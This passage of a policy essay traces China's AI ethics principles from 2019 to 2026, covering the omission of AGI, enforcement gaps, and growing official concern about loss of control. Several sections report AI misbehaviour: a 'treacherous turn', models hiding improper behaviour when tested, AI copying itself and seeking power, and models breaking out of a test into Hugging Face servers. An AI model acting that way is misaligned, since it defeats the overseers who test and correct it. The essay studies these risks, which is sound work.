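| People-centred language | "The people" as a political body | AI should "serve humanity" | Common well-being of humanity | "People-centred" (以人为本) |
| Enforcement | Binding on ministries; proposes heavier penalties | Voluntary | No penalties | No penalties; committee guides implementation |

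### Why AGI dropped out

No committee member seems to have explained publicly why the national text left out AGI and superintelligence, so the possible reasons have to be judged on indirect evidence. There is more evidence for some reasons than for others.

Political caution is the easiest explanation to suspect for the eighth principle's milder wording, but it is hardest to show. The topic was not forbidden, since an institute backed by the same ministry had just used both words in a publication. Li's remark shows that one member wanted to calm fears about uncontrollable AI, and Tan, a senior scientist, tried to do the same in his lecture to legislators. Both said they worried that such fears would slow AI down. That is a motive for milder language, but neither man was talking about the wording of the eighth principle.

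The release notice describes the consultation, which is direct evidence that the committee sought consensus, but it does not show that anyone objected to "superintelligence". BAAI also needed several institutions to endorse its principles, and those principles still included the word. A national text probably had to satisfy more people, including officials with no interest in the subject, so consensus may explain part of the change.

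Many people close to the policy thought superintelligence was remote. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who heads a security centre at Tsinghua, spoke on a panel with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in November 2019. She opened by saying that, as everyone knew, humanity was still far from super-intelligent AI. She was not on the committee and spoke five months after it published, but Tan had taken much the same view a year earlier. Their remarks are good evidence of the prevailing view, which explains why the subject had low priority. It does not fully explain the deletion, because a clause on long-term planning is meant to cover things that are far away.

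Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, gave a cultural version of this explanation. They compared the eight Chinese principles with the seven requirements of the European Union's expert group, and argued that China's leaders ask what AI is doing rather than what it might become. They attributed this to a pragmatic, technically trained elite. Their account fits the Ethical Norms quite well but the 2019 principles less well, because the eighth principle ends with a sentence about what AI might become.

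The committee may also have followed foreign models. MERICS found that key parts of the Governance Principles closely resembled EU guidelines, and took this as a sign that Chinese researchers were looking to Europe. The seven European requirements, as Fung and Etienne list them, cover well-being, fairness, human oversight, privacy, robustness, transparency and accountability. None is about future AI, but these are only headings, and the European draft of 2018 or the final guidelines of 2019 may still have discussed AGI in the text beneath them. TechNode's comparison of BAAI's text with the OECD principles hints that the OECD did not mention AGI. Foreign practice was mixed, however, since the Asilomar principles had dealt with superintelligence in 2017. The committee also had a Chinese precedent from three weeks earlier.

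Another possibility is that Zeng saw no need to repeat in the national principles what he had already said about AGI in the Beijing ones. In his slides of November 2020, he counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide, none of which covered more than 70 per cent of the topics he tracked. He concluded that they should complete one another rather than compete. Another slide shows the national and Beijing principles side by side, as parts of one Chinese system.

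The slides also make it unlikely that Zeng, the committee's lead expert on advanced AI, had lost interest in it. One slide shows machines becoming more human and humans becoming more mechanical, until both arrive at "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". A year after the Long-term Planning clause's three terms had been dropped, he listed them all there in brackets: AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence. Augmented intelligence may have been in that clause because, for Zeng, it seems to have meant people enhanced by machines, the human route to superintelligence. The most likely explanation for dropping the terms is a mixture of consensus drafting and a shared belief that such AI was far off.

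### Who would enforce any of this?

In June 2021, three months before the Ethical Norms were published, MERICS criticized the large gap between China's principles and the standards, laws and company rules needed to put them into practice. Other countries had the same gap, but MERICS thought it was wider in China because the Communist Party relies on AI for political control. Companies face conflicting incentives because the state asks them for ethical AI but also supports them and buys their surveillance products.

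A Megvii executive helped write the national principles, and MERICS names the company among those associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. Megvii had its own AI ethics committee, which was unusual, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined.

Chinese researchers also thought principles were not enough. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) called for supervision that combined ethics, law and policy, and for public debate open to everyone affected.

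The Ethical Norms did little to close the gap. As CSET noted, they specify neither a means of enforcement nor any punishment. They took effect on publication under Article 25, but AGORA's database labels them as not yet enacted. They also cover the state, although AGORA labels them as applying mainly to the private sector. One chapter is for those who make AI policy and supervise its use, and Article 7 forbids the improper use of that power, but the norms set no penalty for officials who ignore it.

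One could reply to MERICS that the government had other ways to apply the principles. Fu Ying said in 2019 that the government would set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test the eight principles and collect feedback, and that AI research projects would have to comply with them. A condition on research money can influence a laboratory more than a code of ethics does. But she was describing plans, and she gave no example of a project that had lost its funding.

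MERICS itself reported that public pressure had worked in some cases. After users objected to the face-swapping app ZAO in 2019, regulators demanded corrections and soon issued rules on labelling synthetic media. A man also won a lawsuit against a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its facial-recognition gates. Chinese regulators and courts could therefore act against companies, but the complaint about the state still applied, because the state kept almost unlimited access to personal data for policing.

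The best reply came later, in rules on ethics review. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates the draft, which would require technology companies, universities and other developers to set up review committees or use outside ones. Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University, pointed out in October 2025 that Article 15 of the measures makes "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) one of the points for review. The 2021 norms use the same wording, and the measures add a procedure, including logs that let investigators trace a fault to the person responsible. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026, and CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence* names the industry ministry among the departments responsible for it.

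This largely addresses the criticism that the principles were only words, but does less to address the one about conflicting incentives. According to CSET's summary of the draft, reviewers must confirm that a technology does not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A surveillance system built for the police would easily meet the second requirement.

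## What became of the concern with advanced AI after 2021?

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses how AGI might escape human control. It appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in June 2021, three months before the expert committee published the Ethical Norms. Its seven authors included Huang Tiejun, a member of the committee, and Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, did not find the arguments especially new, but thought Gao's name made the paper notable. Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

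### The 2021 paper on AGI

Liu and colleagues traced the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can fully explain how a model works, so nobody can confirm that its objective stays the same while it runs. Doctors, for instance, could judge an unexplained diagnostic system only by statistics. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware, which they illustrated with old engineering failures, such as the loss of a European rocket whose hardware could not handle a number with so many digits. The third is "uncontrollability of consciousness", by which they meant an AGI that designs the rules of its own development and keeps improving itself until people no longer understand it. A machine without consciousness could presumably do the same, but they treated consciousness and self-improvement together.

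Liu and colleagues took the term "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It refers to an AI that obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. They saw no need to worry about an AI that people could still control, but they concluded that good behaviour in early tests does not show how a system will behave later, because a system that can analyse its situation can act differently in different circumstances. The AIDP had proposed a shared platform for testing AI systems. If Liu and colleagues were right, a platform that tested only behaviour could not show that an AGI was safe.

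As remedies, they proposed explicit rules for each action, monitoring that would interrupt a system when it strayed, and ways of giving an AGI motives or values that would keep it from harming people. They conceded that the last of these was unsolved, since an AI told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their muscles. Their recommendations are also not quite consistent. They wanted AGI to "learn to learn" and even to develop something like human consciousness, but concluded that it should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

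They also complained that China lagged behind other countries because its universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI security. If they were right, the Long-term Planning clause had had little effect in two years. They did not cite the Beijing AI Principles, although Huang headed the academy that had issued them. Their references include Huang's 2015 article on the superbrain and a 2018 exchange in which Zhou Zhihua advised against active research on AGI and Huang disagreed.

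### "For good" and "under human control"

The early slogans reached the top of the Chinese state in October 2023, when Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it to state China's position to other governments. It has the leadership's backing but imposes no duties on Chinese companies. According to an essay on AI and global governance from South China University of Technology, it calls for AI to be "people-centred" (以人为本) and "for good" (zhineng xiangshan, 智能向善). The initiative also includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which Sheehan considered an echo of the Ethical Norms.

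By March 2024 the slogan "AI for good" had become part of China's diplomacy. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed it first among three aims at the annual session of China's legislature, as Concordia AI reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). His second aim was safety, including human control, and his third was fairness, with an international AI institution under the United Nations.

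Xi used most of this vocabulary in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, quotes him as asking countries to be people-centred, turn AI towards good, strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure safety and controllability" (确保安全可控). The AIDP had used the same phrase, anquan kekong, without mentioning machines that escape control, but Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute concerned with superintelligence, was collecting evidence that China would cooperate, so its memo does not show how typical such statements are.

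### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Chinese standards experts wrote about loss of control in more detail than the diplomats did. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260, which had produced the 2019 white paper on AI security, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework lists risks and sets out technical and managerial measures against them. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), identifies it as the first Chinese framework of its kind with an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The framework does not rule out that AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In 2019 the committee's experts had thought such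 AI remote.

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released a second version of the framework in September 2025. In this version, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence comes before AI's search for resources and power. The drafters also added a principle on "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures, which include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations and always leave the final decision to people. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

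Neither version of the framework is binding. It covers nearly thirty risks, while Sheehan and Singer noted that China's binding AI rules had so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content. But they expected China to turn the framework into standards quickly. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

### The *Qiushi* essay

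On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an essay signed Qing Yuan, whose title translates as "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance". Eleven days later the journal's website reprinted part of it as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

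The language in Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* is much stronger than anything in the four early texts. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reported that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He added that some might take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. He also said that some Chinese readers understood zhineng baofa (智能爆发) as a looser "intelligence burst". An essay in *Qiushi* is not binding, and Qing Yuan did not call for AI development to slow down.

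The warning takes up one sentence of the essay and comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave loss of control for later. Qing Yuan also wrote that countries broadly agree on the slogans "people-centred" and "AI for good", but understand fairness, safety and development so differently that the agreement is hard to turn into technical standards and law.

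### Repetition without citation

The phrase about keeping AI always under human control is the clearest link between the early and later texts. It appears in the Ethical Norms of 2021, the initiative of 2023 and Xi's speech of 2026. The repetition does not prove that the later drafters took the phrase from the Norms, because human control is an obvious thing to ask for and they do not seem to have cited the Norms. The second safety framework names the 2023 initiative as the policy that the first version was meant to implement, and the explicit references seem to go back no further. Qing Yuan cited Xi's speech and none of the texts from 2017 to 2021.

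Officials also kept the older and narrower list of risks. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appears in a section on public safety, near disaster relief and biosecurity, which suggests a concern with large-scale accidents. But Sheehan found that the official explainer referred to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", all of which come from the AIDP's 2017 list of social effects. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology", so officials were not all describing the same danger.

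### The same people

The people involved provide better evidence of continuity than the texts do. Xue Lan chaired the committee that left AGI and superintelligence out of the national principles. In October 2023 he joined several of the world's best-known AI scientists in a paper on extreme risks, which *Science* published the following May. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Xue was also the lead drafter of a 2024 report on AI safety as a global public good. His committee's texts do not show whether he was already worried in 2019.

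In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for people to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The Ethical Norms include a similar right to suspend an AI system.

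In early 2026 the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about superintelligence. In the English excerpts, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described AGI as a tool with broad prospects and superintelligence as something close to a living being, which people might be unable to understand or control. He thought it better to slow down a little than to risk an irreversible outcome. The Chinese text adds that current models had hidden improper behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested. Liu and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2021 for not trusting behavioural tests. Zeng still hoped that machines would develop empathy and altruism of their own, which fits his earlier writing on harmony between people and AI.

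Xue and Zeng became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, who sat on the expert committee in 2019 as a JD.com executive, now heads the Shanghai laboratory, and in 2024 he argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. At least four of the committee's seven original members (Xue, Zeng, Zhou and Huang) later wrote or spoke about the risks of advanced AI.

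The association also reused some of the early wording. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints part of a document from the launch. Its passage on substantial risks calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. Two lines later, it calls for AI to be "safe, controllable, and reliable", which is the AIDP's slogan in a slightly different order. The Chinese version calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. The association's Chinese name also puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name.

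### New duties and powers

| Text or body | Issued or formed by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduced by Xi | Diplomatic statement |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | TC260, joined in 2025 by the emergency response centre; guided by the CAC | Not binding; a basis for standards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Existing institutions, with government support | Represents China abroad; advises the government |
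| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | The CAC, jointly with other bodies | Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | No legal force |

The association gained no power over Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, and its website was only in English. Some members test AI models, but the association itself does not. The British institute tests models itself and had more than 100 full-time staff.

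The guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision) come closest to creating a new duty. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision to users. These provisions concern products already in use, and a company could comply without studying superintelligence.

The regulators' main tools did not come from the early principles either. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) described a system of compulsory model registration and testing that grew out of the state's control of online information. Regulators had since used it for labels on AI-generated content and strict rules on companion chatbots, and were beginning to apply it to agents. Their power to test dangerous models may therefore come more from censorship than from the ethics committee.

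### Where did the concern come from?

Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their case is stronger than they made it, because the state-backed BAAI had named superintelligence two years before the Ethical Norms, which they treat as the concern's first significant appearance in policy. The careers of Zeng and Huang also fit their account well.

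Sheehan was more doubtful, writing in August 2024 that for most of the previous five years it had been "unclear" whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the concern about extreme risks. Those five years began just after the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles came out. He has a good case about policymakers. The regulations that followed the Ethical Norms dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and their safety evaluations were meant mainly to limit the spread of politically sensitive content. Sheehan also thought that leaders who called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI usually had national security and sovereign control in mind. He recalled in an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that two years earlier people had sometimes discussed AI safety in private, but it was not part of mainstream policy discussion.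 "Unclear" is too strong for scientists, since Zhou Zhihua and Huang had published their views and Zeng had put his into a set of principles.

One can also argue that the concern started afresh after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. BAAI held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety in June 2023. That November, China signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese speakers welcomed it. Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year.

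The count is weaker evidence than it seems because it starts after ChatGPT's release and mostly covers work on large models. That focus would have excluded the 2021 paper on AGI even if the count had started earlier. China also had a diplomatic reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration, because its officials feared being shut out of international rule-making.

Foreign influence was still visible in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan explained the danger with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. Zhong cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and the businessman Elon Musk, but no Chinese scientist.

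The dates help to separate the three accounts. The scientists were worried before ChatGPT, but most of the official response came later. Zeng and Huang, two of the leading Chinese advocates in 2023, already knew the subject, and Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, had been raising it in talks since around 2020. Policy documents from 2019 to 2022 contain little on it beyond a vague sentence in the Governance Principles and a line about human control in the Ethical Norms, which suggests that these scientists were not steering policy all along. Singer and colleagues accept much of this, since they trace the association's international origins to Bletchley.

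It is harder to tell whether the line on human control in the 2023 initiative came directly from the Ethical Norms. Drafts or a list of people consulted could settle the question, but the foreign ministry does not seem to have published either.
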